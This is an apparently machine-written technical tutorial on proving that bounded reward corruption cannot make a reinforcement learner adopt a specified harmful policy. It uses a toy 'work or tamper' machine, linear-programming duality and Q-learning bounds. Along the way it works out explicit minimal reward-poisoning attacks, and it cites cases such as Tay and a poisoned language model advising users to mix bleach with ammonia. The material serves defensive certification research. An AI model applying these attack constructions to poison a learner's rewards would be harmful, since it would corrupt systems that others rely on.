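# Certifying that no bounded reward corruption can produce a specified harmful policy

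## What a certificate against reward corruption claims

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores higher. If the scores are wrong, it can learn the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the learner found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets for points, and it lost every race. This happened without an attack, because the score was a poor measure of racing. As an example of a deliberate attack, *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release.

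A certificate against reward corruption is a checkable proof that wrong rewards, up to a stated limit, cannot lead to a stated bad result. Researchers have proved many such results, using different definitions of "limit" and "bad result". A small example shows the differences.

### A two-state example

The usual model of a learner's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Picture a machine that can do its job or tamper with its own equipment. It starts in state s0, the discount factor is 0.9, and every action has a certain outcome:

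| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | work | 1 | s0 | 10 |
| s0 | tamper | 0 | s1 | 8.1 |
| s1 | return | 0 | s0 | 9 |
| s1 | stay | 0 | s1 | 8.1 |

A policy specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The harmful policy here is to tamper in s0 and then stay in s1. The literature calls such a policy the target policy, written π†, because an attacker would aim for it.

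The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards. Working forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Multiplying by 1 − γ, here 0.1, turns the sum into a kind of average reward per step, which is 1 for always working and 0 for the target policy. The Q-values in the table are not scaled this way. Each is the discounted sum of rewards from taking an action once and behaving optimally afterwards. Tampering once has a Q-value of 8.1, out of a possible 10, because the machine misses two steps of work, worth 1 and 0.9, before it resumes working.

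Later proofs rely heavily on the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each pair of state and action, scaled so that the shares sum to one. Always working puts the whole share on "work". The target policy puts 0.1 on "tamper", for the first step, and 0.9 on "stay". The scaled return is the sum of each share times its reward. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) build their method on this identity in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. Corrupting a reward therefore changes the return more where the share is larger. Raising the reward for "stay" by 1 adds 0.9 to the target policy's scaled return, while the same increase on "tamper" adds only 0.1.

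Reward corruption is any difference between the reward the learner sees and the true reward. Everitt and colleagues include sensor faults, software bugs, misread instructions and deliberate hijacking. Grouping these together is right for a proof, because only the extent of the difference matters, not its cause. Certificates against altered observations cover a different case, in which a trained policy receives false information about the state while the true state and the reward function stay the same. Examples appear in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026).

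### The claim and its quantifiers

Write R for the true reward and R̂ for the reward the learner sees. Suppose that corruption can change each reward by at most Δ, and that the learner finds an optimal policy for whatever rewards it sees. Then the claim is:

The harmful policy π† is not optimal under any reward function R̂ that satisfies |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ≤ Δ for every state s and action a.

The claim is difficult to prove because the proof has to cover every corrupted reward table within the limit, and there are infinitely many. In the example, the claim is true for every Δ below one half, as the next section proves. At exactly one half, the target policy can tie with working. A tie counts as a failure under a cautious certificate because the learner could break it either way.

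The certificate guarantees only that bounded corruption cannot produce π†. The resulting policy may still differ from the one clean rewards would have produced. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes stability, which means that corruption changes nothing in the output, from validity, which means that corruption cannot bring about a specified harmful output. A certificate against a specified harmful policy is a validity claim. The paper's example is a language model giving cleaning advice. If corrupted training data change the opening word from "You" to "To", stability is lost, but no one is worse off. If the model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, someone may be badly hurt.

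The claim also needs a budget that limits the corruption. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, prove that for any deterministic policy in a finite MDP, some reward function makes that policy the only optimal one, so an attacker with no limit can always produce the policy they want. Accidental corruption needs a limit too. Suppose a learner sees rewards between 0 and 1, with 1 for "work". Those rewards may be correct, or corruption may have flipped them. The learner sees the same numbers in both cases, but in the second it should do the opposite. Everitt and colleagues formalize this by proving that if every corruption is possible, any learner's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

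A certificate can also be true but irrelevant to a real system if the corruption there exceeds the budget. The same paper considers the assumption that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small amount, and notes that all of its own examples violate it. A short-circuited sensor may show the maximum reward in a state whose true reward is zero. A theorem about budgets is not evidence that corruption in a real system will stay within one.

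### Four choices that fix the meaning

A budget can limit the size of each change, the total size, or the number of things changed, and there is no simple conversion between these measures. Ma and colleagues describe an MDP much like the one above, with two states in which "stay" earns 1 and "move" earns 0, and an attacker who wants the learner always to move. Their attack swaps the two reward values, which changes four rewards by 1 each. The attack measures 1 by its largest single change, 4 by total size, 2 by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares) and 4 by the number of altered records. A budget of 3 therefore allows the attack if it limits the largest change or the Euclidean norm, but not if it limits the total size or the number of records.

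Total size is ambiguous because the total may cover the reward table or all of training. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, note that researchers usually measure the largest change when the learner receives a finished reward table, and argue that the total change over time is more relevant when it learns step by step. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, add up the changes over every step of every training episode. In the two-state example, an attacker could leave the rewards along the harmful path unchanged and show −1 for "work" and for "return". Each step of work then adds 2 to the total. Once the learner stops working, the attack adds nothing, so the total can stay small relative to the length of training. A limit of less than one half on the change to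 each reward would have stopped this attack at the first step.

Limiting the number of corruptions suits gross errors better. Everitt and colleagues allow at most q corrupt states and don't further limit the error in each. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts altered training trajectories, which are recorded runs of states, actions and rewards. A limit on the count doesn't protect the example if a change can be any size. Changing only the reward shown for "stay" to 2 gives the target policy a return of 1.8, compared with 1 for working.

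A certificate must specify the harm as carefully as the corruption budget. Ruling out one exact policy does not rule out similar ones, such as alternating forever between tampering and returning. Zhang and colleagues instead specify harmful actions in some states and leave the other states unconstrained. A target that covers more policies is harder to exclude. For example, suppose corruption can change each reward by up to 0.47. It cannot produce the full target policy, "tamper, then stay", but it can make staying the best action in s1 with a corrupted table that gives 0.53 for "work", 0.47 for "tamper" and "stay", and −0.47 for "return". The machine would still choose to work in s0, but if an accident or exploration put it in s1, it would remain there, even though the certificate against "tamper, then stay" would still be correct.

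Setting a threshold on return avoids having to list harmful policies. Wu and colleagues prove lower bounds on the total reward that a policy earns after training on altered data. In the two-state example, the true return equals the share of discounted time spent working, so a lower bound of 0.8 would limit everything else, including tampering, to at most a fifth of discounted time. This covers harmful policies that nobody listed, but only if the true reward accounts for the harm. A policy can earn a high return while doing something terrible that the reward function omits.

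The claim above concerns the optimum of the corrupted problem, so it describes a planner that finds that optimum exactly, like the one in the offline setting of Rakhsha and colleagues. Actual learners approach the optimum slowly, if at all, and one that stops early may do harm even with uncorrupted rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove results about a particular learning algorithm, Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry per step. Their guarantee holds only after a finite number of steps, which the theorem does not specify. A learner may also never settle on one policy. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore measure, in their online setting, the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the target policy's.

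The deployed policy matters most to a user. Wu and colleagues certify the action that a trained policy takes in a given state, and Ghitu and Wicker certify what a group of language models produces for a given prompt. These results don't require a theory of how training converges, but the certification must be repeated for each new state or prompt.

Last, the corruption may be fixed in advance or may adapt to the learner. Fixed corruption gives each state and action one false reward, so the learner faces an ordinary MDP with false rewards, and "the optimum of the corrupted problem" is well defined. An adaptive attacker chooses each false reward based on the learner's current estimates. Since there is no longer a single corrupted reward table, the claim must hold "for every strategy of the attacker" instead of "for every R̂". Fixed corruption is a special case of adaptive corruption, so a proof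 against adaptive attackers covers both, but a proof against fixed corruption may fail if the attacker can adapt. Zhang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an adaptive attack on Q-learning can make the learner adopt the target policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while fixed attacks can need exponentially many.

### Sound, tight, and the trouble with failed attacks

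A method for producing certificates is sound if it never certifies falsely, and tight if it certifies every budget that is in fact safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never certifies anything is sound. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the related proofs for neural-network classifiers, stress that when a sound method that is not tight fails to certify, either the system is unsafe or the method is too crude, and the failure alone does not show which. Zhang and colleagues leave a gap of this sort. They prove that the attack fails below one threshold and succeeds above a higher one, but they do not settle what happens between the two. Tightness can also be hard to compute. For one way of combining policies by vote, Wu and colleagues prove that computing the tight floor on total reward is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless the well-known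 conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

Testing a system by trying to corrupt its rewards gives evidence only about the attacks tried. In the two-state example with a limit of 0.6 per reward, a tester who alters one reward at a time finds no successful attack. Cutting "work" to 0.4 leaves the target policy's return at 0, still below the 0.4 from working. Raising "stay" to 0.6 brings the target policy's return to 0.54, and raising "tamper" brings it to 0.06, while working still returns 1. Changing "return" does not affect the target policy's return. The system is nevertheless unsafe, because making the first three changes together gives the target policy a return of 0.6, while working returns 0.4.

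A successful attack shows conclusively that the safe budget is below the amount of corruption the attack used, just as a proof shows that the budget is at least the amount the proof covers. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) applies both attacks and proofs to image classifiers. In a test of telling handwritten ones from sevens, with an idealised outlier filter, its attacks could not push the error above 4% even by adding 30% false data, and its upper bound for any attack was 7%. The highest error an attack could cause in this setting is therefore between 4% and 7%, provided that two approximations behind the bound hold.

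Such pairs come from duality, which matches a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem so that any permitted solution of one bounds the value of the other. Suppose we want to maximise x + y, where x and y are at least 0, x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5. The point x = 2, y = 1 satisfies both limits and reaches 3. Adding the two limits and dividing by three gives x + y ≤ 3, which proves without any search that no permitted point does better. The matching minimisation problem is to find the weights on the limits that give the lowest bound. Non-negative weights u and v are allowed if u + 2v ≥ 1 and 2u + v ≥ 1, and any allowed weights prove that x + y ≤ 4u + 5v. For example, u = 1 and v = 0 give a valid bound of 4, while the best weights, a third each, give exactly 3. If x and y are amounts of corruption and x + y is the damage, then a permitted pair (x, y) is an attack and a permitted pair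 (u, v) is a certificate, which anyone can check with a few lines of arithmetic.

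## An exact test for one harmful policy by linear-programming duality

For one target policy in an MDP small enough to write out as a table, we can find the smallest corruption that makes the policy optimal by solving a linear program. This is the same type of problem as the x + y example above, but with more variables. An optimal solution to the dual problem proves that no smaller corruption works, so the certified bound equals the size of the smallest successful attack.

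### The attacker's problem

Suppose an attacker knows the true rewards r and the transition probabilities, and wants the learner to adopt π†. The smallest attack that works is the reward table R̂ closest to r under which π† is optimal, meaning that π† earns at least as much as every other policy. Writing a separate constraint for each policy is impractical, because an MDP with 100 states and two actions per state has 2^100 deterministic policies.

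A much shorter list turns out to be enough. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, the conference version of their longer paper cited above, compare π† only with its neighbours, meaning the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions there are 100 of them. The argument uses an identity for the difference between the returns of two policies π and π′:

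ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σ_s μ′(s) · [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π′(s))]

Here μ′(s) is the share of time that π′ spends in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and then following π. If π′ is a neighbour of π, every term but one is zero. So if π† earns at least as much as each neighbour, no single deviation has a higher Q-value than the target action. Every term is then zero or positive for any other policy, so no combination of deviations can beat π†. The lemma also holds with a margin. If π† beats each neighbour by ε, it beats every other policy by ε, because one can switch a rival's actions to those of π† one state at a time, without ever lowering its return, until it becomes a neighbour of π†.

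This proof assumes an ergodic MDP, one in which every policy visits every state. The two-state example isn't ergodic, since a machine that always works never reaches s1. Ma and colleagues avoid the assumption by comparing Q-values in every state, visited or not. Their conditions are:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′)) for every s and a

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every s and every a other than π†(s)

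The usual equation for optimal Q-values is nonlinear because it takes a maximum over the next action. If π† is to be optimal, its action attains that maximum, so the equation can use the Q-value of that action instead. The equation is then linear in the unknowns R̂ and Q. If the attacker minimises the largest change or the total change, the problem is a linear program. Minimising the Euclidean norm still gives a convex problem, and standard solvers find the global optimum. Rakhsha and colleagues solved the problem in about a hundredth of a second for a chain of four states and in under a second for a chain of 100.

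In the two-state example, call the corrupted rewards w for "work", t for "tamper", u for "return" and v for "stay". The target policy has two neighbours, always working and alternating between tampering and returning. It is optimal exactly when

0.1t + 0.9v ≥ w and 1.9v ≥ 0.9t + u.

The first condition compares the harmful policy with always working. The second requires staying in s1 to be at least as good as returning to s0 and tampering again. The true rewards (w = 1, the rest 0) violate the first condition.

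Papers about attacks set the margin ε above zero so that π† becomes the only optimal policy, but a certificate that counts ties as failures must set it to zero. In the example, making π† win by 0.1 in scaled return requires changing some reward by 0.55, while a tie requires only 0.5. Treating 0.55 as the threshold would wrongly certify budgets between 0.5 and 0.55, which are large enough to produce a tie.

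### Why an attack always exists, and quick bounds on its cost

An attacker with no limit can always succeed, as noted earlier. In an ergodic MDP, one way is to leave the rewards of the target actions alone and cut the reward of every other action until no deviation pays. Since each neighbour spends some of its time on its deviating action, a large enough cut always removes its advantage. Rakhsha and colleagues calculate the cut needed for each state and action:

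χ(s, a) = [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s), or 0 if this is negative,

where μ(s) is the share of time that the neighbour spends in s. (Changing the transition probabilities instead is harder, and sometimes no such attack exists.) Ma and colleagues, whose proof does not need ergodicity, work backwards. They pick a Q-table with ε for every target action and 0 for all others, and read off the rewards that produce it. With ε = 1, the example needs rewards of 0.1 for "tamper" and "stay" and −0.9 for "work" and "return".

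These cuts also give an upper bound on the cost of the best attack. For a learner that maximises its average reward without discounting, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that

(α / 2) · max χ ≤ size of the cheapest attack ≤ ‖χ‖,

where both sizes use the same norm. The number α measures how much the possible next states overlap. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. If two actions lead with certainty to different states, α is zero and the lower bound certifies nothing. Their extended version covers discounting, and there the lower bound for reward-only attacks is still (1 − γ)/2 times the largest χ when α is zero.

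Ma and colleagues state their bounds in terms of ordinary optimal Q-values. Let g be the largest amount by which another action's Q-value exceeds the target action's, plus the margin. Then the largest change to any single reward in the smallest attack is between (1 − γ)g/2 and (1 + γ)g/2.

Only a lower bound can serve as a certificate. In the two-state example with no margin, g is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, so Ma's lower and upper bounds are 0.095 and 1.805. The largest χ is 1, so the discounted version of Rakhsha's bounds gives 0.05 and 1. The exact answer is 0.5. Both lower bounds are sound even though the example is not ergodic, but they certify only 19% and 10% of the safe budget.

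A change of Δ in every reward moves any Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ in Ma's case. To close a gap of 1.9, two Q-values must each move 0.95, so Δ must be at least 0.095. This bound is loose because it assumes that both values move as far as possible, in opposite directions and on every future step, which no actual reward table achieves here. The bound gets looser with longer horizons. At a discount factor of 0.99, it falls to about 0.01, while the exact radius stays at 0.5.

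### From the attack to a proof

The exact certificate comes from the dual of the attacker's problem. The derivation is short if we write it in occupancy measures.

Let D be the set of occupancy measures of all policies, including randomised ones. D is convex, because a mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Write ⟨R, d⟩ for the scaled return, the sum of reward times share. Let d† be the occupancy measure of the target policy and δ = R̂ − r the corruption. The target policy is optimal under R̂ exactly when no d in D does better:

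max over d of ⟨r + δ, d − d†⟩ ≤ 0

The attacker can choose any δ whose entries are at most Δ in size. So some attack works exactly when

min over δ of max over d of ⟨r + δ, d − d†⟩ ≤ 0.

In this order the attacker moves first, so a defender who wants to prove that every attack fails must find a better policy for each corrupted table separately. Both sets are convex, closed and bounded, and the expression is linear in δ and in d, so von Neumann's minimax theorem lets us swap the order without changing the value. After the swap, the defender chooses one d first, and the attacker must find a δ that defeats it.

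The attacker's best reply is simple. Lower by Δ each reward on which d spends more time than d†, and raise by Δ each reward on which it spends less. This reduces the advantage of d by Δ times the sum of the absolute differences in shares, written ‖d − d†‖₁. The result is an exact test:

π† is not optimal under any change of at most Δ per reward exactly when some occupancy measure d satisfies ⟨r, d − d†⟩ > Δ · ‖d − d†‖₁.

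The certified radius follows by dividing:

radius = max over d of ⟨r, d − d†⟩ / ‖d − d†‖₁

Every budget below this number is safe, and at exactly this budget some attack produces a tie. The numerator is how much more true reward the comparison policy earns than π†, and the denominator is how differently the two policies spend their time. A comparison policy that earns slightly more than π† and behaves almost exactly like it can be as good a witness as one that earns much more and behaves quite differently.

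The ratio is not linear, but a standard rescaling turns the problem into a linear program. We multiply d − d† by an unknown positive scale, require the result to have size at most one, and maximise its true advantage. The program has one variable for each state-action pair, one for the scale, and some helper variables for the absolute values.

A reader can check the answer by confirming that d is a valid occupancy measure and then computing two sums. For d to be valid, the shares must be non-negative, and the share of time in each state must match the share arriving there. This check doesn't require trusting the solver, and a machine-checked proof can use the same d as its witness.

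If the budget limits the corruption in another norm, the denominator uses the dual norm, which measures the most that a corruption of size one can change the comparison. For a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards, the dual norm is the largest absolute difference in shares. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

### The two-state example worked exactly

We compare the target policy with "always work". With shares listed in the order work, tamper, return, stay, the occupancy measure of "always work" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the target's is (0, 0.1, 0, 0.9). The true advantage of "always work" is 1 and the sum of absolute differences is 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2, so every budget below 1/2 is safe. Corruption with budget Δ can lower the return from working to 1 − Δ and raise the target policy's return to Δ, so the target's return stays lower until Δ reaches 1/2.

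An attack of size 0.5 shows that this value is exact. The attack lowers the reward for "work" to 0.5, raises "tamper" and "stay" to 0.5, and leaves "return" at 0. The target policy then earns 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as working, and the second condition above also holds. All the corrupted rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a learner that only rejects rewards outside that range would not detect the attack.

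The other two ways of measuring size give different radii and quite different attacks:

| What the budget limits | Size of d − d† in the dual norm | Radius | Cheapest change to work, tamper, return, stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5, +0.5, 0, +0.5 |
| Euclidean norm | √1.82 ≈ 1.35 | 0.74 | −0.55, +0.05, 0, +0.49 |
| Total size | 1 | 1 | −1, 0, 0, 0 |

With a limit on each change, the attacker may as well change the reward for "tamper" by the full amount, even though this affects only a tenth of the target's time. With a Euclidean limit, the attacker changes each reward in proportion to the difference in occupancy, and the change is −(d − d†)/1.82. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in general, the difference between the true rewards and the rewards left by the attack with the smallest Euclidean size is always a non-negative combination of such occupancy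 differences, one for each neighbour that the attack leaves exactly at the margin. They use this result to narrow down the true rewards from the corrupted ones.

The radius also depends on how well the learner optimises. Suppose it may stop at any policy whose scaled return is within 0.1 of the best under the reward it observes. Then the attacker only has to bring π† within 0.1 of the optimum, so ruling out π† requires a comparison policy that still beats it by more than 0.1 after the corruption. The radius falls to (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45. A learner that is still updating its estimates needs separate thresholds.

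The radius also depends on the start state. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.47, the machine kept working in s0, but "stay" became the best action in s1. If the machine starts in s1, staying forever has occupancy (0, 0, 0, 1), while returning and then working has (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0). The true advantage is 0.9 and the distance is 2, so the exact radius is 0.45. A designer worried about accidents that put the machine in s1 should use 0.45 rather than 0.5.

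In practice a learner often estimates its rewards from recorded data. The learner in Ma and colleagues' paper averages all the records for each state and action before it plans. A limit on the change to each record then gives the same radius as before, because an average cannot move further than the largest change to any record in it. If the limit is on the total change instead, the radius grows with the number of records. With n records for each state and action, the attacker needs a total change of n instead of 1 to lower the average for "work" from 1 to 0.

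Ma and colleagues' experiments give some idea of radii in less artificial tasks. In two grid worlds, the smallest attacks with a margin of 0.1 had Euclidean sizes of 2.64 and 0.38, while the full reward vectors had sizes of 21.61 and 11.09. The safe budgets for those target policies are therefore at most about 12% and 3% of the size of the rewards. In the second task, the attacker only had to steer the learner to a more distant goal that already had a higher reward, so it's not surprising that a small change was enough.

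The test needs a table of true rewards, every state, and every transition probability. If the reward table may be wrong by up to η per entry, the safe budget shrinks by η. The test is feasible for a machine with two states or a chain of 100, but not for a language model, whose states include every possible conversation.

### From one policy to a class of harms

Ruling out one exact policy does not rule out similar ones, so most designers would rather limit a type of harm, such as the share of time spent on "stay", whichever policy produces it.

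There is a simple way to do this. Changing each reward by at most Δ changes the scaled return of any policy by at most Δ, because the shares sum to one. Let d* be optimal under the true rewards and d̂ optimal under the corrupted ones. Then

⟨r, d̂⟩ ≥ ⟨R̂, d̂⟩ − Δ ≥ ⟨R̂, d*⟩ − Δ ≥ ⟨r, d*⟩ − 2Δ.

Every policy that is optimal under the corruption has a true return within 2Δ of the optimum. If each state-action pair has a harm score h(s, a), a single linear program can maximise the total harm ⟨h, d⟩ over all occupancy measures d whose true return is within 2Δ of the optimum. The program's value is an upper bound on the harm that corruption within the budget can cause.

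In the two-state example with Δ = 0.1, "work" must take up at least 0.8 of the time. The machine has to tamper before it can stay in s1, and the flow between the states allows at most nine steps of "stay" for each step of "tamper". So "stay" can take up at most 0.18 of the time, with 0.02 on "tamper". This bound is valid, but the true value is 0. The machine always works at this budget, because working still gives a reward of at least 0.9 and everything else gives at most 0.1.

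The bound is 1.8Δ, so it rises linearly from 0 at Δ = 0 to 0.9 at Δ = 0.5. The true maximum stays at 0 until Δ = 0.5, where it jumps to 0.9. At Δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.18. The policy that reaches this value works on most steps, tampers with a probability of about 2.4% on each step, and stays in s1 once it gets there. It is close to optimal under the true rewards, but no corruption of 0.1 makes it optimal, because a learner mixes two actions only if they tie, and that tie needs a corruption of 0.5. The linear program admits every policy that is close enough to optimal under the true rewards, whether or not a corrupted reward table could produce it.

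We could try to repair this by applying the exact test to each harmful d in turn. A policy with occupancy d can become optimal within the budget only if

⟨r, d′ − d⟩ ≤ Δ · ‖d′ − d‖₁ for every occupancy measure d′.

This gives the right answer in the example. Compared with always working, a policy with a share w on "work" loses 1 − w in return and lies at a distance of 2(1 − w), so only w = 1 passes when Δ < 0.5. However, the distance on the right-hand side now depends on the unknown d, and the set of policies that pass is generally not convex.

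A small case shows how this happens. Suppose a learner maximizes its long-run average reward, and it makes one choice and then collects the same reward on every step forever. Option 1 leads to room E, option 2 leads to E or F with equal chances, and option 3 leads to room G. The true rewards are 0 in E, 1 in F and −0.5 in G, so option 2 is best, with an average of 0.5. A corruption of 0.5 per reward is enough to make option 1 tie for best, by raising E and lowering F until both are 0.5. It's also enough to make option 3 tie for best, by lowering both E and F and raising G. But these attacks change E in opposite directions. For a mixture of options 1 and 3 to be optimal, E and G must have the same reward and F's must be no higher, which takes a corruption of 0.75. At a budget of 0.5, the set therefore contains both options but not their mixture, so no list of linear limits describes it.

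Better algebra is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study a designer who wants the smallest change of rewards, in Euclidean norm, that makes every near-optimal policy belong to an approved set. If the set contains harmful policies instead, the designer becomes an attacker who will accept any policy in it. They prove that the size of the smallest change is NP-hard even to approximate within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The set can contain exponentially many policies, and each may require a different corruption. The difficulty disappears if actions do not affect which state comes next, because the attacker can then treat each state separately.

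Buchheim and Duer (2025), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, find the same divide for linear programs in general. They ask whether adjusting only the objective, within linear limits, can make a target solution optimal. If the target fixes every variable, an efficient test exists. If it fixes just one variable at zero, as "the machine never works" does, the question is NP-complete, whether one harmful optimum is enough or all optima must be harmful. Their theorem is about arbitrary linear programs, so it doesn't prove that those derived from MDPs are equally hard, but it does suggest that the class problem differs in kind from the single-policy problem. They also show that if the target leaves ℓ variables free, solving at most 2^ℓ linear programs settles the question, which is practical when ℓ is small.

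A designer with a short list of harmful policies can run the exact test on each and take the smallest radius. If the list is long or nobody can write it down, the single linear program above is the practical choice, although it is looser than the exact test.

### Large corruptions that change nothing

The size of a corruption can be a poor guide to its effect. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Here φ(s) is the potential of state s, which can be any number. Researchers call this potential-based shaping and use it to speed up learning.

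The added rewards cancel along any path, except for the potential of the start state, because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters and the next step subtracts the same amount. No policy can influence the start state's potential, so every policy's scaled return shifts by the same constant, −(1 − γ)φ(s0).

In the two-state example, a potential of 0 in s0 and 100 in s1 raises the reward for "tamper" by 90, lowers "return" by 100 and "stay" by 10, and leaves "work" at 1. The target policy still earns 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 and the machine still works forever, although someone comparing the two reward tables would be alarmed to see a reward of 90 for tampering. The largest change to any reward is 100, which is 200 times the certified radius.

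Ma and colleagues ran this comparison in the two-state MDP where their attack swaps the rewards for "stay" and "move". Like the attack, shaping changed each of the four rewards by 1, but the policy stayed the same and the planning algorithm converged after one iteration.

A norm budget therefore excludes some harmless corruptions, so the certificate is overcautious but still sound. This is easy to correct by subtracting, before measuring a corruption, the shaping term that leaves the smallest remainder. The potentials enter linearly, so finding the best ones is another linear program. If the remainder is below 0.5 per reward, the machine in the example is safe, however large the original change was. Shaping the true rewards adds no safety, because it leaves the numerator and denominator of the radius formula unchanged. Multiplying all the true rewards by ten multiplies the radius by ten,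 but that only helps if the corruption doesn't grow with the scale of the rewards.

### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

The linear conditions in this section predate the study of attacks. In 2000, Ng and Russell asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal, a problem they called inverse reinforcement learning. For finite MDPs, their answer is a set of linear inequalities requiring the observed action in each state to be at least as good as every alternative. They wanted to infer an expert's goals. An attacker replaces the expert's policy with π† in the same inequalities and looks for the solution closest to the true rewards. A certificate proves that no solution lies within the attacker's budget.

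Operations researchers had been working on a more general version of this problem. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews their work, which starts from a decision and looks for an objective that makes it optimal. When the original problem is a linear program, another linear program finds the smallest change to the objective that makes the decision optimal, with size measured by either the total change or the largest change to any entry. Choosing a policy is a linear program over occupancy measures with the rewards as its objective, so this result covers the attacker's problem. Some applications are benign, such as setting road tolls so that drivers prefer the routes the road authority wants them to take.

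A well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so "explains" any behaviour. An attacker can use this by moving every reward to the midpoint between the highest and the lowest, which changes no reward by more than half the range and makes every policy tie, including π†. So if true rewards run from 0 to 1 and ties count as failures, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.5 per reward for any MDP or target policy. The two-state machine has a radius of exactly 0.5, so it is as robust as any such system can be.

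## Q-learning when every reward can be shifted by a bounded amount

The exact radius of 0.5 assumes a learner that receives one finished reward table and finds the optimal policy for it. Many learners instead receive rewards one at a time, so an attacker can adapt during learning. Zhang and colleagues prove safety thresholds for this harder case, where the learner uses Q-learning and the attacker may shift every reward by up to Δ.

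### The learner and the attacker

After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward r and arriving in s′, a Q-learner updates the matching entry in its table of estimated Q-values:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here δ is the attacker's shift and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest current estimate in the next state. Suppose the two-state machine has the correct entry of 10 for "work", α is 0.1, and the attacker lowers the next reward by 0.5. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the entry falls to 9.95.

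The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-table entry, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. The attacker knows the MDP and the algorithm, and sees the Q-table, the action, the true reward and the next state before choosing δ. Only future random draws are hidden from the attacker.

The thresholds below concern the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-table entry in each state. Random exploration can still lead to harmful actions. With ε = 0.1 and two actions per state, a machine that has learned to work still tampers on one step in twenty.

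### Why the attacked Q-values stay in a band

Let Q* be the true optimal Q-values. The central theorem is that, whatever the attacker does, every entry of the learner's table eventually lies within Δ/(1 − γ) of its value in Q*. The theorem requires that the learner visit every state-action pair infinitely often, which exploration ensures in Zhang and colleagues' setting, and that the learning rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Such rates shrink slowly enough for the entries to change by any amount, but fast enough for random noise to average out.

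The proof compares the attacked learner's Q-table with two hypothetical tables. All three start out equal, and the proof updates them along the same sequence of states and actions, the one the attacked learner goes through. The second table's updates add Δ to every true reward, and the third table's updates subtract Δ.

The second table never falls below the attacked one. Suppose that this holds at some step, for every entry. Then the next update of the second table gives

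(1 − α) · Q₊(s, a) + α · [r + Δ + γ · max Q₊(s′, a′)] ≥ (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

The inequality holds term by term because the old entry is at least as large, Δ is at least δ, and raising the entries of a table cannot lower their maximum. Both weights are non-negative because α is at most 1. The other entries don't change, so the ordering holds after this step and, by induction, after every step. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the third table stays at or below the attacked one. *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Q-learning under Diminishing Step-Size from Control-Theoretic View*, a 2022 convergence analysis, uses the same kind of induction to bound ordinary Q-learning from above.

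The two imaginary tables are easy to analyse because their reward shifts are constant. Q-learning converges as long as every state-action pair keeps being visited, however the actions are chosen, so each table converges to the optimal Q-values for its own rewards. Adding Δ to every reward raises every Q-value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), and subtracting Δ lowers every Q-value by the same amount. The attacked table stays between the two, but it may never converge.

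Zhang and colleagues state the band without a margin. But a comparison table can approach its limit from outside the band, so the proof gives the band plus a margin that shrinks to zero. The thresholds still hold, because Δ must be strictly below them.

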